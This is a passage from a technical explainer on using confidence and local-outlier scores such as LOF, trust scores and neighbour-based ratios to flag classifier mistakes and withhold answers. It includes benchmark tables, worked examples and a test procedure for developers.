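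The true labels suit the measure's usual purpose of checking data that people have already labelled. Introduction to Machine Learning, a university course, recommends proximities for finding outliers or mislabelled examples in hand-labelled data. Rhodes and colleagues applied the measure to handwritten digits and found that some of the most outlying digits might be hard even for a person to read. On a small set of iris flowers, the examples with high scores were the ones the forest had misclassified.

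That match is less impressive than it looks, because the measure uses the true label, which in effect is already enough to identify the forest's mistakes. GAP proximities to a class add up to its share of the vote, so an example that the forest gets wrong has less total proximity to its true class than to another, and its measure is likely to be high.

For a new input, only the predicted class is available. Suppose a forest trained on 100 examples gives an input whose true class is A a proximity of 0.1 to each of eight examples of class B and two of class A. The forest predicts B with 80 per cent of the vote.

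| Class used | Sum of squared proximities | Raw measure |
|---|---|---|
| A, the true class | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 5,000 |
| B, the predicted class | 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 | 1,250 |

The input is a strong outlier in its true class but much less of one in the class the forest predicted. When the predicted class replaces the true one, the score tests whether the input is typical of the predicted class rather than whether its label is correct. It will miss a confident error if the input lies deep inside the wrong class.

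The new version also overlaps with the vote share. Suppose the predicted class has vote share s, spread evenly over m of its training examples. The sum of squared proximities is then s²/m and the raw measure is n × m/s², so the only information the measure adds to the vote share is m.

With GAP proximities, m can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose one input always lands in a leaf with the same 50 examples of the predicted class, and another always lands with the same five. Both have a vote share of 1, but their raw measures are 50n and 5n, so the input with more neighbours looks like the greater outlier. GAP proximities cause this by dividing each tree's vote among the examples in the leaf. Breiman's original proximities don't, and they give n/50 and n/5, which is the sensible order. A developer who wants to use m as a warning should therefore test both definitions on new inputs, along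 with the plain vote share.

### Learning how much to rely on the neighbours

The trust score uses only distances and the predicted class, not the classifier's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines distances and probabilities in a method called NeighborAgg. The method finds the K nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance D into a similarity, exp(−D), which is 1 for an identical example and falls towards 0 with distance. With ten classes and K = 10, this gives 100 similarities. A small neural network uses these and the classifier's ten probabilities to compute a new score for each class. The score for the predicted class is the estimate of how far to trust the prediction.

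The network learns its weights from labelled validation examples that are separate from the training data. It has C²(K + 3) weights for C classes, and Xiong and colleagues suggest K = 5 for tabular data and K = 10 for images. With K = 10, that is 1,300 weights for ten classes and 130,000 for a hundred, so problems with many classes need far more validation data.

The table gives some of their results as the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

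| Data (classifier) | MSP | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (logistic regression) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters (random forest) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Satellite measurements (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Satellite measurements (random forest) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Credit card defaults (random forest) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits (neural network) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
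| CIFAR-10 (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The trust score was far better than confidence at flagging errors by logistic regression on the letters data, probably because straight boundaries are too simple to separate 26 letters and the neighbours can correct for this. It did worse than confidence for a random forest on the same data. It did worst on credit card defaults, where the two classes probably overlap heavily.

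NeighborAgg did at least as well as both in every row, but its advantage over confidence ranged from almost nothing to 14 percentage points. On seven tables, it also beat versions of itself that used only the neighbours or only the probabilities. A small network trained on labelled examples could improve on confidence without any neighbours, so only the comparison with the probability-only version shows what the neighbours add.

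The image results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who found little gain on digits or CIFAR-10. The classifiers probably differed in quality. In this experiment, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the CIFAR-10 answers almost at random (AUROC 0.56), but its average precision for right answers was still 0.83. A random ranking's average precision is roughly the classifier's accuracy, so the accuracy must have been about 80 per cent, compared with 93.56 per cent for Jiang and colleagues' network.

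The same figures show how much it helps to consider the predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance, which ignores it, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the digits, while the trust score had 0.96.

### How local density changes the correction

Xiong and colleagues also examined how NeighborAgg changes the classifier's confidence in dense and sparse regions of the data. They sorted the test inputs by local density, which they measured as an input's average similarity to its K nearest neighbours in one class.

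For correctly classified inputs, NeighborAgg raised confidence where the neighbours were close and lowered it where they were far. For misclassified inputs, it generally lowered confidence at every density, and most in dense regions.

A learned score therefore lowers confidence in sparse regions, as LOF would, including for some correct answers. But its largest corrections to wrong answers come in dense regions, where LOF does not flag them. The labels of many close neighbours provide strong evidence about the answer, while those of a few distant neighbours provide little evidence either way.

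How surprising this result is depends on which class supplied the neighbours. They came from the input's true class according to the paper's text, but from the predicted class according to the chart's caption. The two classes are the same when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, many close neighbours in the true class make the mistake easy to detect, whereas many in the predicted class would seem to support the wrong answer. The result is easier to understand if the text is correct.

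NeighborAgg also weighted the neighbours and the classifier's probabilities differently by class. On the satellite data, it tended to give the probabilities less weight in classes where it gave the neighbours more, with a correlation of −0.90. The data have only six classes, so this is suggestive at most.

### Why the ideal score is a ratio

The trust score and NeighborAgg are computed from the labels of nearby examples. A score can instead use whether the classifier was right on nearby examples, as in the local accuracy test for patients. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derived such a score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses.

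Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs at x among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. A system has to choose which inputs to answer. Suppose that it currently answers a region U containing 1 per cent of all right answers and 0.5 per cent of all wrong ones, and withholds a region V containing 1 per cent of the right answers and 0.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Swapping the two regions keeps the number of right answers the same and removes some wrong ones. The ratio p_c/p_w is 2 in U and 5 in V, and a swap like this is possible whenever the system answers a region with a lower ratio than one it withholds. The best system therefore answers every input whose ratio

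p_c(x) / p_w(x)

is above some threshold. Any score that puts inputs in the same order is equally good.

This is the same order that Chow's rule gives. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r(x) the chance of an error at x, then

p_c(x) / p_w(x) = (1 − r(x))/r(x) × (1 − a)/a

The last factor is the same for every input, and the overall density of inputs cancels, as it does in Chow's rule.

MSP is ideal in this sense if it equals the true chance that the answer is right. Heng and Soh also use the logit margin, the difference between the two largest class values before softmax. It ranks inputs in the same order as MSP when there are two classes, but the order can differ when there are more. An advantage of the margin is that its ranking doesn't change when all class values are divided by the same number.

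### Estimating the ratio from distances

To estimate the ratio without relying on the classifier's probabilities, Heng and Soh run the classifier on its labelled training examples and sort them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their first score, Δ-KNN, relies on neighbours being closer where data are denser. In d dimensions, if the k-th nearest of N examples is at distance r, the density is roughly proportional to k/(N × r^d). If the k-th nearest right example is at distance u and the k-th nearest wrong one is at distance v, the estimated density of right examples divided by that of wrong ones rises with v/u, and the other terms are constant. Δ-KNN is log v − log u, except that Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the k nearest examples, which worked slightly better. If the right examples are about 2 away and the wrong ones about 3, the score is about log 1.5, or 0.41.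 If the wrong ones are only 1.6 away, it is about −0.22.

Δ-MDS does the same with Mahalanobis distances. It fits one set of class means and a covariance matrix to the examples the classifier gets right, and another to those it gets wrong. It then compares an input's distances to the nearest mean in each set.

Heng and Soh tested these scores mainly under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when a classifier of photographs receives sketches. The table below gives AURC multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The image columns are averages over ordinary ImageNet photographs and mixtures of these with newly collected photographs, sketches and damaged images. The last column is for product reviews under shift. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text, and it was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

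| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | ResNet-50, images | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Logit margin | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-MDS | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN and logit margin | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
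| Δ-MDS and logit margin | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.9 |

Separating the examples the classifier got right from those it got wrong improved both distances in every column, often by a lot. Plain distance was worse than MSP for all four classifiers, even though many test inputs were unlike the training data. This is evidence against LOF, which was not tested but also ignores which examples the classifier got right.

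However, the new distance scores alone did clearly worse than confidence (MSP) for ResNet-50 and slightly worse for the reviews. Combining them with the logit margin worked best on images, but most of the gain over MSP with CLIP and EVA came from the margin, which doesn't use neighbours. With CLIP, the margin alone lowered the AURC from 11.5 to 7.39, and adding Δ-KNN lowered it to 6.43. On the reviews, Δ-MDS combined with MSP did best, at 13.6, only slightly better than MSP alone.

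### Accurate classifiers leave few mistakes to learn from

Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS need examples that the classifier got wrong, and an accurate classifier produces few, especially on its training data. If a network gets 99.9 per cent of 50,000 training images right, only 50 wrong ones remain. With k = 25, Δ-KNN would average the distances to half of them, so its score would be a poor measure of what happens near a particular input. The proof that Δ-KNN approaches the ideal ratio requires k to be a vanishing share of the wrong examples.

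Δ-MDS would be harder to fit. Fifty misclassified examples can't determine a covariance matrix for 512 features, because they vary in fewer than 50 independent directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. With ten classes, there would be about five misclassified examples for each class mean, and some classes might have none.

The few training mistakes may also be unrepresentative. A network that fits nearly all its training data tends to miss only mislabelled or very odd examples, while its mistakes on new inputs can be ordinary. This could help explain why the distance scores did well with CLIP and poorly with ResNet-50. CLIP had never learned the labels of the training images, so its mistakes on them were like those it would make on new images. It also got about a fifth of ordinary ImageNet test images wrong, and at that rate the 1.28 million training images would give about 250,000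 mistakes. But ResNet-50's features may simply suit distances less well, since the plain distances did badly with it too.

Heng and Soh tested smaller labelled sets with CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the logit margin alone had an AURC of 4.83 on the same scale. Adding Δ-KNN lowered this to 3.98 with all the labelled images, 4.58 with 1 per cent of them and 4.81 with 0.1 per cent, so it helped less as the set shrank but did no harm. Adding Δ-MDS gave 4.13 with all the images but 10.5 with 1 per cent, more than twice the AURC of the margin alone. The test removed correctly and incorrectly classified images together, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when mistakes alone are scarce.

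The trust score avoids the problem because it needs no examples of mistakes. NeighborAgg is trained on the correct class of every validation example, but when the classifier is nearly always right, few of those examples show when a confident prediction should be overruled.

Developers can get more representative mistakes from labelled inputs that the classifier has not trained on. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 such inputs, but if it is 99.5 per cent accurate, developers need about 100,000 to collect the same number.

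## Combining the scores and testing them on one's own classifier

A developer can also use an outlier score and a confidence score together without training anything on past mistakes. The simplest such system sets a threshold for each score and withholds an answer if the input looks too unusual or the classifier's confidence is too low. It answers an input that barely passes both checks, whereas the best theoretical rule adds the two concerns together and may withhold an answer.

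### Measuring a system with two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues propose two measures for these systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. For one pair of thresholds, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the number of accepted right answers divided by the number of in-distribution inputs. Combining them gives

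F1 = 2 × accepted right answers / (accepted inputs + in-distribution inputs)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test has 500 foreign inputs and 1,000 in-distribution ones, of which the classifier gets 900 right. A system that accepts 800 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 60 foreign inputs has an F1 of 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. Accepting exactly the 900 right answers would give only 0.95, because recall is measured against all 1,000 in-distribution inputs, including the 100 that the classifier gets wrong.

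DS-AURC extends AURC. Coverage here means the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, and many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. DS-AURC finds the lowest selective risk that any pair gives at each coverage, then averages these risks over all coverages.

Both measures use thresholds chosen on the evaluation data, so adding a second score can never make the results worse. If that score is useless, its best threshold accepts everything. Even random numbers could bring a small improvement by luck. Like the F1 in the 64-dataset experiment, DS-F1 counts accepted right answers as successes, so it is a poor guide to how many mistakes a system catches.

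### What a second score added on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that pairs ordinary image collections with foreign ones, some similar and some very different. Li and colleagues used it to test a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 (77 per cent accuracy) and a vision transformer on ImageNet (82 per cent). They kept MSP as the confidence score and paired it with a range of outlier scores, including the k-nearest-neighbour distance but not LOF. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs, multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

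| Scores | CIFAR-100, similar foreign images | CIFAR-100, very different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| MSP and k-nearest-neighbour distance | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

Adding the neighbour distance to MSP lowered the area by 2.5 and 5 per cent when the foreign images were similar, and by 9 and 19 per cent when they were very different. DS-F1 changed less, and on ImageNet it stayed at 0.71 with similar images and 0.79 with very different ones.

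These gains would probably be smaller in most deployments. Franc and colleagues point out that foreign images can make up more than half of the OpenOOD test data, which is unrealistic. A score that detects foreign inputs can contribute less when there are fewer of them.

Better training helped at least as much as adding a second score. Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 network on images blended with other images and textures, and averaged its weights during training, which raised its accuracy to 82 per cent. With MSP alone, the new network had an area of 173 on similar foreign images, while the original network's area stayed at 196 or above whichever second score was added. On very different images, the new network's area was 314, about the same as the original network's with the best second score.

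One experiment used separate data to set the thresholds for MSP and an outlier score. The foreign images were CIFAR-10 photographs in that data and handwritten digits in the test data. The outlier score was ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing a score from the class values. The pair had an F1 of 0.260 on the test data, compared with 0.244 for MSP alone and 0.249 for ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given the pair 0.319. The poorly matched thresholds therefore lowered the pair's F1 by 0.059, more than three times its 0.016 gain over MSP.

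### Merging two scores into one

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, merge the two scores so that the system needs only one threshold. Their method, SIRC, leaves the confidence nearly unchanged for ordinary inputs and lowers it sharply for outliers. With MSP as the confidence, it ranks inputs by

doubt = (1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

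where S is a second score that is low for outliers. The constant a is the average of S on in-distribution data minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. Setting them requires no foreign examples.

LOF with its sign reversed could serve as S. If LOF averages 1.1 on in-distribution data, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second factor is 1.05 for an input with a LOF of 1.1, 2 for a LOF of 1.4 and 21 for a LOF of 1.7. An answer with an MSP of 0.99 at a LOF of 1.7 has a doubt of 0.21, the same as an answer with an MSP of 0.80 at a LOF of 1.1.

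If MSP rounds to exactly 1, the first factor is zero and no LOF value can raise the doubt. Computing 1 − MSP by adding up the probabilities of the other classes avoids this problem. A few extreme LOF values can also inflate the standard deviation and make the formula respond too weakly to LOF.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on 200 ImageNet classes. One of their second scores measured how far an image's features lie outside the main directions in which the training data vary. On its own, it found mistakes no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 against 0.90 for MSP. Combining it with MSP lowered MSP's AUROC for mistakes by less than 0.002. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of right answers, the combination cut the share of random-noise images accepted from 57 to 11 per cent, but the share for images from similar ImageNet classes stayed at 60 per cent. When mistakes on ordinary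 images accounted for most of the loss, MSP alone was best.

Combining the scores can make performance worse. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same pair of scores slightly improved AURC on CIFAR-100 but slightly worsened it on ImageNet, where it rose from 241 to 245 with similar foreign images and from 98 to 103 with very different ones.

A weighted sum is simpler. *CORE* (2026) subtracts each score's average on the training data, divides by its standard deviation, and adds the results. Franc and colleagues instead tune the weight on labelled data that include foreign inputs. They combined MSP with the k-nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 and required the system to accept 80 per cent of ordinary images and at most 21 per cent of foreign ones from CIFAR-100. The error rate among accepted ordinary images was 0.65 per cent, against 0.68 per cent for MSP alone, a difference of about two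 errors in 8,000 accepted images.

### A test procedure

Since LOF is missing from most of these comparisons, developers have to test it on their own classifier.

1. Set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training the classifier or choosing its settings. Divide them into three parts, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) does: one for fitting combined rules, one for choosing among them, and one for the final test. Keep all inputs from the same patient or customer together.
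2. Fix the feature space, the distance, k and the reference set before looking at any errors.
3. Sort the inputs by LOF, divide them into ten equal groups and plot the error rate in each.
4. Withhold the same number of answers by LOF and by confidence, and compare the errors that remain.
5. Check whether errors become more common as LOF rises among inputs with equal confidence.
6. Repeat the comparison on data from a later period or another site.
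7. Set the threshold for deployment on labelled data that the final test does not use.

Step 2 reduces the risk of choosing a setting that scored well by luck. Five layers, six values of k and three reference sets make 90 versions of LOF. If a test has 50 errors among 10,000 inputs, and all 90 versions are unrelated and no better than chance, the best of them will still have an AUROC of about 0.60. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but a developer who wants to try several versions should compare them on the second part of the data.

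### A case with 10,000 inputs and 500 errors

Suppose the final test has 10,000 in-distribution inputs and the classifier gets 500 wrong. The ten groups of 1,000, ordered from lowest to highest LOF, contain 42, 40, 41, 39, 42, 43, 46, 50, 57 and 100 errors. If LOF were useless, a group would have 50 errors on average, and chance could easily shift a group's count by 14 either way. Only the last group clearly stands out, so LOF helps predict errors at the top of its range but is of little use elsewhere.

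The table compares several rules for withholding answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Answers withheld | Errors caught | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 5.0% |
| Highest LOF | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 4.4% |
| Lowest confidence | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 2.8% |
| Either of the two rules above | 1,800 | 290 | 210 | 2.6% |
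| Lowest confidence | 1,800 | 315 | 185 | 2.3% |
| Fitted combination | 1,000 | 258 | 242 | 2.7% |

Choosing inputs to review by LOF finds twice as many errors as choosing them at random, so LOF does help flag errors. Choosing them by confidence finds two and a half times as many errors as LOF for the same number of reviews.

A confidence interval for this comparison depends only on the errors that one rule catches and the other misses. Suppose both rules catch 60 errors, only confidence catches another 190, and only LOF catches another 40. The difference is 150 errors, with a standard error of about √(190 + 40), or 15. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 120 to 180 errors, or a difference in selective risk of 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

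Withholding an answer whenever either score flags the input lowers the selective risk from 2.8 to 2.6 per cent and requires 1,800 reviews. Withholding the 1,800 least confident answers instead lowers it to 2.3 per cent, because the 800 inputs that only LOF flags contain 40 errors, while the next 800 in order of confidence contain 65.

A fitted combination can use LOF more selectively. The one in the table withholds 1,000 answers, 900 of which confidence alone would also withhold. It releases the other 100 that confidence would withhold, which contain 10 errors, and instead withholds 100 that contain 18, so it catches eight more errors. The standard error is √(10 + 18), or 5.3, so the 95 per cent interval runs from two fewer errors caught to 18 more. This corresponds to a change in selective risk between an increase of 0.03 percentage points and a reduction of 0.20, so this test can't show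 that the combination is better. With 40,000 inputs and the same proportions, the combination would catch 32 more errors, with an interval of 11 to 53, which would be enough to show that it is better.

For more complicated rules, a developer can get the interval by bootstrapping. A program draws 10,000 inputs from the test set with replacement, recalculates the difference between the rules, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If several inputs come from one patient, the program should draw patients at random and include all of each patient's inputs, since the classifier's errors on one patient tend to occur together.

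### Does LOF add anything at equal confidence?

For step 5, the developer can divide the same 10,000 inputs into bands by confidence and split each band in half by LOF score.

| Band | Errors in the half with lower LOF | Errors in the half with higher LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident 1,000 | 120 of 500 | 130 of 500 |
| Next 2,000 | 58 of 1,000 | 72 of 1,000 |
| Next 3,000 | 33 of 1,500 | 47 of 1,500 |
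| Most confident 4,000 | 14 of 2,000 | 26 of 2,000 |

The halves with higher LOF contain 50 more errors in total, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 90. LOF therefore seems to add some information, even though the fitted combination had no proven advantage. But confidence still varies within each band, so the inputs with high LOF may be the ones the classifier is less confident about.

Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer errors. With ten confidence bands and ten LOF groups in each, a cell would hold about 100 inputs and five errors, and chance alone could move its error rate by four percentage points. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) show in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* that this kind of sampling error disappears only as the groups grow. They also warn that opposite errors can cancel within a group. A classifier may be overconfident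 in one sparse region and underconfident in another, and a group defined by density alone would mix the two.

Matching inputs by confidence avoids the bands. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for 504 ImageNet classifiers in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*. They measured each image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space, then compared the fifth of images with the smallest average distance to the fifth with the largest. They drew 10,000 images at random from each group and paired each one with an image of similar confidence from the other group.

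For more than 80 per cent of the classifiers, accuracy differed significantly between the matched groups, and most classifiers were less accurate on the isolated images. Rescaling the confidence to match overall accuracy didn't noticeably reduce the difference. This is the best evidence that neighbour distances contain information that confidence lacks. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 images, or 10,000 per group, so the matched samples must contain repeats, which make the differences look more certain than they are. The study also used plain distance, not LOF.

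Xiong and colleagues used the finding to correct the classifier's confidence. One of their methods groups inputs by confidence and distance, then shifts every confidence in a group by half the gap between the group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, every confidence in it falls by 0.05. Correcting only half the gap limits the error introduced by small groups, whose accuracy estimates are unreliable. The corrected confidences matched observed accuracy better, but the researchers did not measure how many more mistakes they would help an operator catch.

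### Other data and the final threshold

A threshold that works on held-out data from one source can fail on data from another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a confidence threshold for photographs of the back of the eye, aiming for 95 per cent accuracy among the accepted answers. On new photographs from the original source, accuracy was 94.7 per cent at 88 per cent coverage. On two outside collections, the threshold rejected more photographs, but accuracy still fell to 85.0 per cent at 67 per cent coverage and 66.5 per cent at 59 per cent coverage. Step 6 would show whether LOF flags the confident mistakes that remain in such collections.

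If the number of reviews is limited, that limit sets the threshold. When staff can check a tenth of all inputs, the threshold is the value that a tenth of the held-out inputs exceed. A target for selective risk needs a margin. In the worked case, using confidence leaves 250 errors among 9,000 answers, or 2.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.4 to 3.1 per cent. An operator who has promised at most 3 per cent should therefore withhold somewhat more answers.

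When foreign inputs are expected, their share of all inputs matters too. Suppose a system accepts 90 per cent of ordinary inputs and 30 per cent of foreign ones. If 1 per cent of inputs are foreign, they make up 0.3 per cent of those accepted, but if 20 per cent are foreign, they make up 7.7 per cent. When the share is unknown, Franc and colleagues recommend setting limits on the two acceptance rates, which don't depend on that share.

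A single outlier threshold can reject a much larger share of some classes than of others. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that a threshold that accepted 99 per cent of all scores on tissue images rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. The paper therefore used a separate threshold for each predicted class. Each class then needs enough examples, because with only 50, a 99 per cent threshold depends on the single most extreme one.

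To see which classes a threshold affects, Hasler and Fischer plot the number of accepted inputs for each combination of true and predicted class as coverage falls.

After deployment, an operator can track the share of inputs that score above each threshold without labels. A sudden rise shows that the inputs have changed, but errors may not have increased. To measure errors, the operator still needs labels for a random sample of accepted answers. With a selective risk of 2.8 per cent, a sample of 500 should contain about 14 errors, though chance could make the count anything from 7 to 21. A sample of that size can reveal a doubling of the risk but not a small increase.

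### How the test can mislead

| Problem | Effect on the test | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on training data | Hides errors in sparse regions | The error rate is far lower than on new data |
| Duplicates in the training and test data | Makes the classifier look better, and changes the link with LOF | Many test inputs are almost no distance from a training example |
| Wrong labels in the test data | Counts some right answers as errors | Experts agree with the classifier on many of its confident "errors" |
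| Too few errors | Lets chance decide which score wins | The winner changes from one random split to another |
| Changing reference data | Makes new kinds of input look familiar to LOF but not to the classifier | A fixed set of old inputs gets different LOF values |

Testing LOF on the classifier's training data would miss most of the errors that LOF is supposed to find, because accuracy on training data overstates accuracy on new data most for isolated inputs. Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy on isolated images was 31.67 percentage points higher in the training data than in the validation data. For images with close neighbours, the difference was only 0.6 points.

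Duplicates can distort the result in either direction. If an unusual test image has one copy in the training data, the classifier has probably memorised the answer, but most of the image's 20 nearest neighbours are still far away, so its LOF stays high and looks like a false alarm. If the training data contain 30 nearly identical images of the same patient, LOF is low and the classifier is right, which makes LOF look better than it will be for new patients. Removing the duplicates and repeating the test shows how much they affected the result.

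Wrong labels lower the measured AUROC of both scores if they occur at random. Suppose that 100 of the 500 apparent errors are correct predictions with wrong labels. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 for the real errors would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.74, because it would do no better than chance on the other 100. If people mislabel unusual inputs more often than ordinary ones, LOF will be credited with detecting classifier errors when it has actually detected labelling mistakes.

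An operator who adds recent inputs to keep LOF up to date changes the reference data. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the classifier starts making mistakes on its images. Their LOF scores are high at first but fall as the operator adds the new images to the reference set, even though the classifier hasn't been trained on them. The operator should add data to the reference set only when retraining the classifier on the same data, and should then measure the error rates and set the thresholds again.
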